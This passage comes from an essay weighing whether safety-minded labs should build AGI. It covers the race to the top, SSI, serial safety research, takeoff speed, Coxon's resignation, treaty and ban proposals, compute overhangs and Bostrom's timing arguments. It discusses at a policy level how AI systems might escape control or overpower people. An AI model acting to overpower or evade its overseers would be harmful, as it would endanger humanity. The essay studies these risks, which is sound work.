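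Karnofsky expects practices to spread because a company will copy something that already works elsewhere much more readily than it will experiment, for instance with its own ways of protecting a model from theft. In the same 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he says he thinks a frontier company can also try out policies that regulators could later make compulsory. Anthropic has also lobbied for binding rules. The Decoder reports that it published a framework aimed mainly at the American federal government, and that Amodei wants an agency with the power to block or withdraw models that pose unacceptable risks, much as aviation regulators inspect aircraft. Rivals will find it harder to call a rule unworkable if one of them already follows it. A laboratory that did not build frontier models could recommend the same rule but could not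 show that a company could follow it and make money.

Mowshowitz's main objection is that Anthropic is "racing to superintelligence in order to also race to the top", and that its example leads others to join both races. He considers Anthropic's own standards "woefully inadequate", so he thinks that getting its rivals to adopt somewhat better practices doesn't justify bringing about superintelligence sooner.

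Amodei concedes part of this. He writes that the race to the top works better for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field", and adds in a footnote that it still works from behind, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz uses this to argue that a company could push its rivals to improve from second place or a tie for first. This seems right as far as it goes. The race to the top is a good argument for being close enough to the front that researchers and governments pay attention. It is a weaker argument for leading, because the leader also accelerates the field most, and Amodei does not weigh that against the extra influence. He relies on Anthropic's record, saying that the company has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes does the right thing at a cost, but says that at other times it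 does not.

This debate stems from a disagreement about how hard it is to make AI safe. Amodei believes developers can make the risks "very small" with the right choices, which would make it very valuable to bring every company up to the standard of the best. But if no existing practice could control a superintelligence, every company could meet that standard and still have no method that works.

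### Spending a lead on caution

Karnofsky also wrote that a careful laboratory with a lead of several months could have AI systems at about human level before anyone else and set them to work on safety. The systems might do "huge amounts of automated alignment research", which means trying to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. If that failed, they might produce demonstrations of the danger strong enough to persuade other people to stop.

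The idea is attractive because a laboratory running 10,000 copies of a system that worked as fast as a person would get 2,500 years of research labour in three months. Karnofsky thought that only months might separate human-level AI from far more capable AI, but that this could still be enough time for a lot of work. However, the copies would have to share a limited number of chips and wait for experiments to finish. They would also have to be trustworthy already, at least for this work, since people would struggle to check so much research in three months.

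The laboratory must then choose to use its lead in this way rather than to get further ahead. Karnofsky acknowledged that it is hard to know whether it would. Until AI systems are dangerous enough to threaten humanity, he wrote, there is always an argument for moving fast and raising money now "to stay relevant so we can do good later". He saw no failsafe way to decide how far to trust a laboratory's leaders, and he said that, of the interventions on his list, helping an AI company had the greatest potential for harm.

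Investors make that trust harder to justify. In *Anthropic*, a critical note on the company's 2023 statement, Matuschak complained that the statement hardly discussed incentives, although the company's founders, funders and staff would all face strong pressure to go faster. That pressure has grown. In November 2026 Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Each of the seven founders now has a stake worth more than $20 billion. Holding back a model for safety would reduce the value of those stakes if it hurt the share price.

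Anthropic has some protection against this. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh its social mission against its shareholders' interests. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can appoint four of the seven directors. But the seven founders can dissolve the trust if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders support them. Roberto Tallarita, who teaches at Harvard Law School, told NPR that founders and employees could use this power in a dispute over whether to delay a very advanced model for a couple of months of extra tests. A lead is supposed to help in situations much like this one. The arrangement protects the mission fairly well from outside shareholders but much less from the founders.

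Amodei replied on the day of the listing that Anthropic would "not bend to either business or political pressure" and would take as long as it needed to be confident that its systems were safe. He also argued that the money put the company in a stronger position to do the right thing. This could be true, since a company with more cash can survive a delay that would ruin a poorer one. According to the Los Angeles Times, he told CNBC that a developer used to driving at 60 miles an hour could now drive at 200, and that pacing meant choosing 90. That would give up much of the possible speed but would still be 50 percent faster than before.

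Using a lead this way also fits awkwardly with Amodei's denial that Anthropic is trying to build safe AI first, because only a company that is ahead has a lead to use. Anthropic does openly hope, in a policy statement on AI leadership in 2028, that democracies will secure a "commanding lead" by that year and avoid a "neck-and-neck race" with China. But a national lead gives American companies time only if they do not use it up racing one another. If three American laboratories are a month apart, a two-year lead over China does not let any one of them stop for six months without falling behind the other two.

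### Safe Superintelligence Inc.

Sutskever tried to shield his work from short-term commercial pressure by starting a company with nothing to sell. In June 2024 he and two co-founders announced Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI), with "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". According to its website, the company plans to "advance capabilities as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead". It would not have to rush out a product each time a competitor did, and it could devote to research the computing power that other companies use to serve customers.

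Hetzner (2024) noted at the time that the founders had not explained how they would pay their bills or earn a return for their investors. SSI's reported funding had nonetheless reached $8 billion by October 2026, including $5 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* Patient investors can postpone the need for revenue but not remove it, and superintelligence is the only product the company originally promised them. That could give SSI a stronger reason than Anthropic has to build superintelligence soon. SSI does not explain on its website how it would tell whether safety was still ahead.

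The plan also gives up most of the race to the top. A company that works in seclusion gives its rivals little to copy and tells regulators little about what is coming. If it did go straight to superintelligence, the public would move from ordinary AI products to that system in a day. For everyone outside the company, that would be a hard takeoff, even if the research had taken ten years.

Sutskever has since softened the plan. In a November 2025 interview quoted by Marketing AI Institute, he said that "even in the straight shot scenario, you would still do a gradual release". According to The Decoder, his reason was that people may need to see powerful AI before they will regulate it. In August 2026, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported that the company might soon show its first product. If SSI starts selling a language model, it will enter the competition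 it set out to avoid.

### What would have to be true

Whether a careful laboratory should build depends on whether its entry would remove more risk of catastrophe than it adds. Suppose, for illustration, that entry brings AGI forward by six months and that each month of lost preparation adds half a percentage point to the chance of catastrophe. Entry then adds three points, so the laboratory's research, its influence on rivals and law, and its use of any lead must together remove more than three.

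The benefits add up, so the case can survive if one of them fails. For example, a laboratory that never gains a lead may still have spread good practices. The harm depends on how much the laboratory's entry hastens AGI, and therefore on whether someone else would have built it anyway. If entry moves the date forward by two weeks, the harm is a quarter of a point, and almost any useful safety work justifies it. If entry moves the date forward by two years, the harm is twelve points, and the laboratory would have to do an extraordinary amount of good to justify it. All of this assumes that the laboratory is more careful than its competitors and stays so as it grows rich.

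Takeoff speed changes which benefits of building at the frontier matter. In a soft takeoff, good practices have years to spread and legislatures have time to act, so a laboratory could do most of its good from second place, without pushing the frontier forward. In a hard takeoff, rivals and governments can do little after AGI arrives, and much more depends on what the leader does in the few months it has. To do good then, the laboratory would have to be in front, recognise what was happening and stop while its competitors were still trying to catch up.

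## The case against building AGI for now

Most people who oppose building AGI now would like someone to build it later. In *Request* (2023), Nate Soares of Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) asked the people advancing the frontier to stop, but he also called building AGI eventually "imperative". He objects to building AGI before anyone understands how to control it.

People who share his view all rely on an argument about time, but they disagree about whom to ask to stop. Some ask individuals and companies not to build AGI, even if their rivals do. Others want a treaty under which each leading country would stop only if the others did, and the countries would inspect one another. Others want governments to ban superintelligence until it is safe, and to enforce the ban even against countries that never accepted it.

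### Safety work that has to happen in order

Adding people speeds up some kinds of research, but not those in which each step has to wait for the one before. In *A note about differential technological development*, Soares (2022) supposes that making AGI safe takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces, so 180 people could complete them in five years. The other 100 form four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people work on them.

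In this example, researchers can finish with a year to spare if AGI is 26 years away. If someone's work brings AGI forward by two years, it arrives in year 24, before they can finish, even if the same work completed all 900 person-years of the other research. Soares therefore rejects the common defence that frontier research is good on balance if it advances safety more than capabilities.

He thinks the slow part is mostly theory, such as finding the right concepts to describe how a mind pursues a goal. *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work* repeats two of his examples of such work, Einstein's general relativity and Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry. By contrast, thousands of people can observe the behavior of existing models at the same time.

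If Soares is right, Karnofsky's plan for using a lead is weaker than it looks. A laboratory with a three-month lead could run any number of copies of a human-level system, but no single line of thought could last longer than three months. To do 25 years of sequential work in that time, the copies would have to think a hundred times faster than people.

Readers of the post replied that its examples come from mathematics and theory, and that engineering goes much faster when more people work on it, as in wartime. One answer was that engineers can divide up a problem only once someone has worked out what to build, and AI safety has not reached that point. A harder problem for Soares is that AI research may have slow steps too. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* considers cases in which such limits slow or prevent an intelligence explosion. Soares's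 argument works only if safety has to wait for new theory while developers can reach AGI by enlarging and adjusting the systems they already have. Recent progress makes the claim about AGI plausible, but the claim about safety is a judgement about a science that does not yet exist.

Nobody knows how many years the sequential work needs, and the value of a little extra time depends on that number. If every length from zero to 25 years is equally likely, each additional year before AGI adds four percentage points to the chance of finishing, and a laboratory that hastens AGI by six months reduces that chance by two points. But if the work almost certainly needs about 25 years and AGI is two years away, six months hardly matters, and only a halt lasting decades would help. Mowshowitz, in *AI #194*, reports that in November 2026 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's baseline scenario had an intelligence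 explosion in 2027. If AGI is that close, Soares's example strongly supports a long international ban but gives a single company only a weak reason to abstain.

### Hard and soft takeoff

In a soft takeoff, safety researchers can continue their work after AGI arrives. If they need fifteen years and AGI is five years away, a ten-year takeoff gives them the other ten, with real human-level systems to study. A two-month takeoff leaves them almost ten years short. One of Soares's readers hoped for "alignment escape velocity", in which methods that work on today's AI let that AI help find methods for the next generation, so that safety always stays slightly ahead. The reader expected that developers would have to agree not to build anything more capable than they knew how to control.

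A hard takeoff also removes the chance to correct mistakes. In a passage that Katja Grace quotes in an essay on slowing AI, Yudkowsky distinguishes having a time limit from having to succeed on the first critical try. He thinks either would be extremely dangerous on its own. Researchers could learn from failure until time ran out if they had unlimited safe retries, or prepare for a single try if they had unlimited time. If a hard takeoff came soon, they would have limited time and only one try.

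Yudkowsky and Soares think a soft takeoff would still be dangerous. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers grow AI systems through training rather than designing them, so nobody chooses the systems' drives. Developers can safely test their methods only on systems too weak to overpower people. The methods must then work on a system strong enough to do so, and if they fail there, developers may not get another try. A slow takeoff still includes that step, but it allows many more tests beforehand, and each system would differ less from the one before, so the lessons should carry over better. How much this reduces the danger depends on whether an AI's behaviour changes gradually as it gains power or abruptly once it could overpower people.

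Another argument for restraint applies even if takeoff is soft. In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, Conjecture (2023) compares each advance in capability to rolling a die that is more heavily weighted towards catastrophe each time. If five successive advances carried risks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 per cent, the total chance of catastrophe would be about 28 per cent, whether they came a month or a year apart. Waiting helps only if researchers use the time between advances to make the next one safer, and a soft takeoff gives them that time only if developers don't use it to make more advances.

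### Asking people to abstain

In 2023, Soares asked people who advance the AI frontier deliberately and for its own sake to stop, calling what they do "highly anti-social". He exempted safety researchers whose work sometimes advances the frontier as a side effect. A reader objected that nearly everyone would claim the exemption. Soares admitted that some would, but he thought enough people were advancing the frontier openly to make the request worthwhile.

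Safety research is hard to separate in practice from research that makes models more capable. One reader pointed out that Hyena Hierarchy, a paper on a design meant to let language models handle much longer texts, cited interpretability research by Anthropic. Someone suggested measuring each technique's effects on safety and general performance separately. That would identify techniques that make a model stronger immediately, but not ideas that help someone else build a stronger model two years later.

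Conjecture, an AI safety company, considered it dangerous to argue that a small advance does no harm if others would soon have made it anyway. Paul Christiano had made a similar argument about reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers. Conjecture replied that progress compounds, so a small gain now could bring lethal AI much closer.

A commenter who had worked on alignment at DeepMind showed that this does not follow if growth is exponential. If capability doubles every year, a discovery that raises it by 10 per cent brings every later level about seven weeks closer, whenever the discovery is made. Earlier discoveries do save more time if growth is faster than exponential. If each doubling takes half as long as the last, for example, the same discovery saves about eleven months when made ten years before the runaway point, but about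 five weeks when made one year before it. Conjecture's other reply, that small contributions add up, is stronger. If fifty groups each excuse their work because it brings AGI only one week closer, together they bring it almost a year closer.

The other argument is that researchers should close overhangs by drawing out everything existing models can do, so that nobody discovers it all at once later. Conjecture answered that this means discovering new capabilities. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to reason step by step. A small group of people around the text game AI Dungeon knew the technique for a few years before it spread, and laboratories then trained models to use it. The DeepMind commenter asked why anyone should believe that this delay had slowed progress "drastically", and said that earlier discovery has a benefit as well as a drawback.

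Conjecture also wanted a higher standard of proof for such arguments. People gain money and prestige by advancing AI, and any group can do it without the others' consent, so the most optimistic group tends to decide for everyone. The commenter had felt the opposite pressure, because safety researchers disapprove of capabilities work. That pressure may exist within a safety team, but it is less reassuring about a company whose founders have become as rich as Anthropic's.

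### Coxon's resignation and the dispute over stopping alone

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon did roughly what Soares had asked by announcing his resignation from Anthropic. The 27-year-old mathematician had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes his statement that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that people at Anthropic understood the stakes but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. He also suggested a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

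Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months and left before any of his shares vested, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He said he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he feared what it would do as the pressure grew. His account is therefore better evidence of what people inside the laboratories expect than of present misconduct.

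*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly called Coxon correct even though he has stayed at the company. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 per cent and wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He added that current models could not cause extinction and that Anthropic was trying its best. His statement supports the premise that safety work is unfinished, but it does not show whether leaving Anthropic helps to finish it.

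Anthropic can presumably replace Coxon, so his departure can have delayed AGI only slightly, but his announcement drew more than 125 million views. Later that autumn Scott Alexander called this combination of quitting and publicity SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", and argued against it. He applied the term to people who say that companies, their worried employees and even whole countries should stop without waiting for their rivals.

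Alexander still supports a global pause. As Mowshowitz summarises him in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, he thinks humanity will have to fall back on the people inside the laboratories if no pause comes, and he fears that the campaign for unilateral stopping will persuade the most careful of them to leave. Mowshowitz agrees that a pause probably won't happen and that much of the hope therefore lies in this fallback, which he considers Alexander's strongest point. He also accepts that the campaign would damage the fallback if everyone followed it. But he thinks one more resignation could help or hurt, and he expects public resignations to make a pause more likely.

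Their disagreement depends largely on how well the fallback would work. Alexander thought a really good version had at least a 90 per cent chance of success. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, found it "extremely wild" to expect one side to solve alignment with a lead of six to twelve months. Each careful employee who leaves a laboratory could significantly reduce the chance of success if Alexander is right, but would reduce it only slightly if Habryka is.

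Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, says that companies must stop the AI race unconditionally. After Amodei's first essay on pacing, he compared the race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He wrote that Amodei wanted to slow to about 50, and objected, "You need to stop the car!" After Amodei's second essay, Häggström changed the 50 to 85. Amodei had promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable.

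Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that there are six more generations of Claude between the start of runaway self-improvement and the point of no return. Waiting 14 days at each generation would delay that point by 84 days if all progress stopped during the waits, but staff could still do research themselves or with older models. Amodei also proposed waits of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry, which on the same assumptions would add twelve to eighteen months, but Häggström says Amodei would not adopt them alone. Amodei had called the 14 days a small first step and an experiment. Häggström's objection would also apply to a larger step, since he thinks anyone on course to destroy the world must take every chance to delay it, whatever rivals do.

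### Whether countries could agree to slow down

Yudkowsky himself doubts that a few companies can do much by declining to build AGI. Grace quotes his guess that if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world about a year later. He thinks that five other developers will be able to build a lethal system within two years of the first. He therefore wants governments to act, so the usual objection to him is that they never could.

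In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) challenged the assumption behind that objection. Grace, who founded AI Impacts, had noticed that people worried about extinction would try to design a safe machine capable of taking over the world, yet thought it hopelessly ambitious to ask others not to build a dangerous one. She wanted them to hold both plans to the same standard. She tentatively favored slowing AI and considered a wide range of methods, including limits on computing power, changes to what journals publish, and agreements between laboratories on when to pause.

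She listed valuable technologies that people had held back out of caution or on ethical grounds. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Geneticists agreed to pause some early recombinant DNA experiments and then adopted guidelines. Hardly anyone pursues human cloning, and countries reached that position without an explicit treaty. China imprisoned a scientist there who edited the genes of babies. Economic pressure can also be weaker than people suppose. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial diseases killed about 300,000 Americans a year.

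These cases refute the claim that people always build whatever is useful. They are less reassuring about AGI, because no country would have expected to dominate the others by cloning humans, and no cloning company was raising tens of billions of dollars. In many of her cases, people also slowed a technology without stopping it. Nuclear non-proliferation, which she also mentions, is a closer precedent for a ban that has to hold everywhere for decades, and nine countries have nuclear weapons.

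Grace also disputed that the competition to build AGI is an arms race, in which each side does best by building whatever the other does. In her simplest model, each of two players can pay one unit to build AI. If the AI destroys everything, both lose ten. If it doesn't, a player who built alone takes ten from the other. Working through her payoffs gives each player's best choice:

| Chance that building destroys everything | If the rival holds off | If the rival builds |
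|---|---|---|
| Below 45% | Build | Build |
| 45% to 90% | Hold off | Build |
| Above 90% | Hold off | Hold off |

She stressed that she had made the numbers up. For example, she treated extinction as no worse than losing to the rival. If it is ten times as bad, a player should hold off alongside a cautious rival once the risk exceeds about 8 per cent. But if the rival is already building, the player should still hold off only once the risk exceeds 90 per cent, because the rival has already created the danger. At moderate levels of risk, the model therefore gives much stronger support for a treaty than for stopping alone. It leaves out a drawback of joining in, since a second builder may make the first one hurry.

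In another of her models, each player divides its effort between safety and speed, and half of one side's safety work also protects the other. She gave unsafe AGI only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom and assumed that the rival spent nothing on safety. The player that cared about safety still did best by putting all its effort into safety and giving up any chance of winning. This answers the fear that holding back would let careless developers build AGI first, but only if those developers use the safety research.

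Grace pointed out that if only the fear of being overtaken by China stops America from accepting limits, then China is well placed to propose them. She thought a slowdown of even a year or two would be worthwhile, because relations between countries shift and public opinion can change fast, as it did in February 2020. She also guessed, without much evidence, that convincing the ten most important leaders of AI laboratories would be enough for a decent slowdown. By 2026 several of them said publicly that they wanted to slow down, but they were still competing.

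Some of their employees have asked for less than a treaty. In a July 2026 letter, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they urged the American government to support international work on the tools needed to pace AI development, but they did not ask anyone to stop yet.

### A ban

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop development now. In their 2025 book, they propose gathering the most powerful AI chips in places that international inspectors can monitor, and suggest making it illegal to keep more than eight of the best chips of 2024 anywhere else. They would also outlaw publishing research on more efficient AI methods. They think other countries should be ready to destroy a prohibited data centre if the country that built it ignores every warning. Support for a ban extends well beyond MIRI. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*,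 50,000 people, including leading AI scientists, signed a letter calling for a moratorium on superintelligence.

MIRI's governance researchers turned the idea into a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibits training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations, well below most outside estimates for GPT-4, the leading model of 2023. Members would have to declare any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and open it to inspection. They would also prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating easier to hide. People could keep using existing AI. The draft depends on agreement between the two strongest countries, but it also provides for action against countries that stay out.

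The proposal described its plan as technically workable if countries adopted it at once, but conceded that the political will did not exist and that progress in AI could make the plan less effective. Each improvement in algorithms lets a smaller cluster do the same work, so a fixed limit on computing power grows weaker unless the ban on research holds. Inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can detect a few people with a new idea. Models that can already help with AI research make enforcement harder, because inspectors would have to watch how people use them as well as how developers train new ones.

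A ban could also concentrate power. The countries that run the inspections would decide who may use large computers, and one of them might continue a secret project after the others stopped. Mutual inspection is meant to prevent this, and supporters of a ban can reply that unchecked development could concentrate power far more, in whichever company or country reaches superintelligence first. But that reply assumes the inspectors would notice a secret project in time, which matters most if takeoff is hard.

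A pause might also end in a sudden catch-up, as critics such as Nora Belrose warn in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023). A reader of her essay replied that supporters of a pause intend it as a stopgap until stronger international rules are in place. MIRI's draft agreement would limit the stock of unused ideas by banning the research that produces them. But chip factories could keep running under inspection, so if the agreement collapsed after ten years, developers could use ten years' worth of additional chips at once.

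## The case for moving faster now

Because a pause could end in a sudden catch-up, some people conclude that delay in general tends to make a takeoff more abrupt, and that the world would be safer if AGI came soon. Others accept that haste adds to the danger but think waiting would do more harm, because about 170,000 people die every day and a superintelligence might save most of them.

### How a shortage of chips could soften a takeoff

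In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described a hardware overhang. By the time researchers discover how to write human-level software, the world may have far more computing power than one copy needs. Suppose each copy needs 100 chips. A developer that makes the discovery when it has 100,000 chips can run 1,000 copies. If the discovery comes five years later and the developer has doubled its stock every year, it can immediately run 32,000 copies, and AI research could accelerate much more abruptly. With the earlier discovery, the developer would have to wait for factories to make more chips, and people could use that time to study the system.

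People also use "overhang" for the catch-up that might follow a pause. Someone who fears only this kind should want steady progress, whether fast or slow. Bostrom's kind of overhang is a reason to hurry, because chips are scarcer now than they will be later.

### Altman's "safest quadrant"

Altman gave the best-known version of the argument in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). He wrote that "a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one", and that OpenAI would therefore release a series of increasingly powerful systems. People could adapt to each one, and governments could regulate as they learned. He also wrote that, of the four combinations of short or long timelines and slow or fast takeoffs, many at OpenAI thought a short timeline with a slow takeoff was the "safest quadrant". A short timeline seemed to him to make coordination easier and to leave less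 of an overhang, which would slow the takeoff.

Two writers on LessWrong later reconstructed the case in more detail, without fully endorsing it. They conceded that a long timeline with a slow takeoff would be safer still if people could choose it, but they argued that a slow takeoff is more likely if AGI comes soon. Only a few laboratories were then at the frontier. All were Western, most took the danger seriously, and they needed so much computing power that outsiders could easily see who was building what. The writers expected more competitors later, some of them in China.

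The number of competitors did grow. Sutskever, for example, started Safe Superintelligence the following year. But this is a poor reason to move even faster, because the growth is partly a result of haste. A visible race attracts founders and investors.

A reader objected that takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology, so hurrying doesn't let a company choose a soft takeoff. In the reader's invented odds, haste cuts humanity's chance of survival from 1 per cent to zero if the technology allows a fast takeoff and alignment is hard. If overhangs matter a lot and alignment is merely tricky, haste raises the chance from 5 to 50 per cent. Someone who thinks the two cases equally likely should favour haste, because it raises the average chance from 3 to 25 per cent. That gain depends on the guess that haste makes survival ten times more likely in the second case, and the reader gave no evidence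 for it.

Altman also suggested that the most advanced developers might eventually agree to limit how fast they increase the computing power used for new models. This fits badly with his worry about overhangs, since unused computing power would build up if chip factories kept producing. Scott Alexander doubted the plan for a different reason. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, published on Astral Codex Ten, he compared OpenAI to an oil company that keeps pumping oil while promising to handle climate change superbly at some indefinite future date.

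### Losing a year now to gain half a year later

In a comment on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, Christiano called it very plausible that making AI look a year more advanced now would bring AGI forward by only about half a year. Progress also depends on investment, better chips, trained researchers and new products. Impressive AI speeds these up, but they still take time, so progress slows again after the initial jump.

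For example, suppose that in January 2023 AGI is ten years away, and a laboratory releases a model that would otherwise have appeared in January 2024. Suppose also that this release moves the arrival of AGI from January 2033 to July 2032. Researchers lose the year they would have spent with the weaker model, but they gain half a year with the stronger one, because they have nine and a half years to work with it before AGI instead of nine.

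If a one-year advance now brings AGI forward by a fraction f of a year, researchers lose one early year and get back 1 − f of a later one. The advance is worthwhile only if a later year is worth more than 1/(1 − f) early years, which is 2 when f is a half, 5 when f is 0.8 and 10 when f is 0.9.

Christiano guessed that most safety work in 2023 was less than a tenth as valuable as work done close to a catastrophe, though he thought the average gap was smaller. His estimate implies that haste does less harm than it first appears to, but he still concluded that faster progress was probably harmful by 2023. He thought it had stopped being helpful around the time of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Conjecture, which he was arguing against, put the change at GPT-2, a year earlier. He has since called for a pause.

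The value of the trade also depends on when the extra half-year comes. If progress slows soon after the jump because developers have used up the easy improvements, researchers get extra time with models only slightly better than those they had. They would gain much more from extra time with systems close to AGI. If AGI is only a year or two away, developers have already used up the early, less valuable time they could have traded.

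The half-year figure is itself uncertain. A researcher at AI Impacts replied that preliminary, unpublished work there had looked at AI and other technologies and found no sign that a large advance slowed later progress. If that holds for AI, a one-year advance brings AGI forward by a full year. The researcher stressed that the dataset was small and the analysis far from rigorous. Another commenter imagined the opposite extreme, a button that completes half of all the remaining research at once and then halts progress until the date when that half would have been finished anyway. AGI would still arrive on the original date, but researchers would have much stronger models to work with during the wait. The commenter thought it prudent not to close an overhang without being sure of the conditions under which doing so helps.

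### Guessing which shortage comes last

The physicist and AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objects that the argument for haste requires people to know which obstacle to AGI will be overcome last. If it is a shortage of chips, AGI will arrive when there are barely enough of them, and the takeoff may be gradual. If it is a missing idea, chips will accumulate until someone has the idea. In Byrnes (2023), *"Endgame safety" for AGI*, he says this is very difficult to guess, and he believes that a "massive compute overhang" already exists. If so, it is too late to avoid one by hurrying, though finding the missing idea sooner would still stop it from growing.

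Byrnes uses neuroscience as an example. Another writer had warned that understanding the brain better would shorten the final stage before AGI, since it might supply a missing idea. Byrnes pointed out that someone who wants the final stage to start early could just as well welcome that understanding. Whether a discovery counts for or against haste depends on what else is still missing when it is made.

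He also disputes that time near the end of AGI development is so much more useful for safety research than earlier time. He writes that bringing the final stage forward by several years is like having every safety researcher hibernate for those years. Researchers near the end will have better systems to study, but careless rivals will be close behind. If the researchers find that the whole approach to building AGI is unsafe, they may have no time to start again. They will also have to do any sequential theoretical work that nobody did earlier.

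One of his readers suggested a reason for haste unrelated to chips. Suppose AI systems will soon do most research, and three companies have the best ones. If one company devotes its systems to safety, a third of automated research goes to safety. Two years later there may be eight such companies, and the share falls to an eighth. But a company that competes at the frontier will also use its systems to build better models, so the share could be far below a third from the start.

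### Looking for overhangs in other technologies

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) tested the fear that progress would suddenly catch up after a pause. It examined several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where a steady trend paused because of an outside cause, then grew rapidly back towards its old path. It found no good example.

The land speed record came closest. It rose steadily until 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work. Engineers developed jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get one until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, which then rose very fast for two years but did not quite return to its old trend. Few people were spending money on record-breaking cars, and someone might have adopted the new technology sooner in a more valuable field.

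The capacity of optical cables also stalled and then caught up, but for a technical reason. The next generation of cables needed three design changes at once, while most earlier generations had needed one. AI Impacts set this case aside because no outside event caused the pause. The case is closer to Byrnes's missing idea than to a lifted ban, and it shows that rapid progress can follow when engineers solve several problems together.

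AI Impacts offers several reasons why overhangs seem rare. People seldom lift a restriction completely, and even the geneticists' pause on recombinant DNA was followed by strict guidelines. Investors and skilled workers leave a field that a government has banned. A pause in AI would also reduce the demand that funds better AI chips. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* makes the same point about investment in chip factories and research.

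Critics reply that AI may be unusual. One argued in a comment to AI Impacts that computing power may be the main constraint on AI and will keep getting cheaper even if developers pause. A reader of *Against "argument from overhang risk"* imagined Nvidia releasing three new generations of chips during a three-year pause, each four times better than the last. A billion dollars would buy 64 times as much computing power after the pause. This assumes that Nvidia would improve its chips just as fast after losing its AI customers. That might be nearly true for a short pause, because engineers would already have designed the next generation.

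The historical search is moderately good evidence that a pause doesn't automatically lead to a leap. The evidence would be stronger if more of the technologies had paused for outside reasons while their main ingredient kept improving. The search is barely relevant to Altman's argument, which is about how many chips exist when AGI first arrives.

### Whether any overhang is left to avoid

In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was seeking investors for a plan to expand the world's chip production, at a cost that might reach $7 trillion. Critics charged that this undercut his case for building AGI soon, because if AGI is safer when computing power is scarce, he should not also want many more chips to exist by the time it arrives.

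He could answer that a developer that uses each new chip as it arrives never builds up an idle stock. That is a fair reply about pauses, but the danger Bostrom described remains, because chips used to train one model or serve customers can run copies of a new one the next day. The developer in the earlier example could have run its 32,000 copies without ever having left chips idle.

Heavy spending on computing therefore reduces the jump that could come from a sudden increase in spending, but it also enlarges the stock of machines that the first AGI could use to improve itself. Some money is still unspent, such as the proceeds of Anthropic's share sale, which the company can turn into computing power only as fast as suppliers can build chips and data centres. The argument for reaching AGI before chips become plentiful was stronger when the largest clusters were small. Each year of rapid construction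 weakens it, and further haste now would mostly add to that construction.

### What a year of delay costs

Someone who rejects the overhang argument can still want AGI soon for the sake of people who would otherwise die before it arrives. Bostrom has come close to supporting both faster and slower development, depending on whose lives he counts.

Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) considers everyone who might ever live. Each year's delay in settling space prevents a vast number of possible lives, but extinction would prevent all of them. Because galaxies last for billions of years, the paper concludes that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. A one-year delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by one part in a billion.

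That calculation leaves out other dangers that continue during the wait. If war or pandemics carry a 0.1 per cent chance of ending civilisation each year, and a safe superintelligence would remove that danger, a year's delay has to cut the risk from AI by about 0.1 percentage points just to keep the total risk the same. Binder (2021) weighed these two kinds of risk in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* and was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent from AI could be a rational gamble for humanity.

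In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts only the people who exist now. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will soon die without it, and replies to Yudkowsky and Soares that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. If a superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, people would live about 1,400 years on average before dying of accidents or other causes. Building it at once would then increase life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, where x is the chance that it kills everyone. This holds for any x below about 97 per cent.

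But the 97 per cent figure comes from comparing building AGI immediately with never building it. Most people who oppose building it now would rather wait, so it is more useful to compare building it this year with building it next year.

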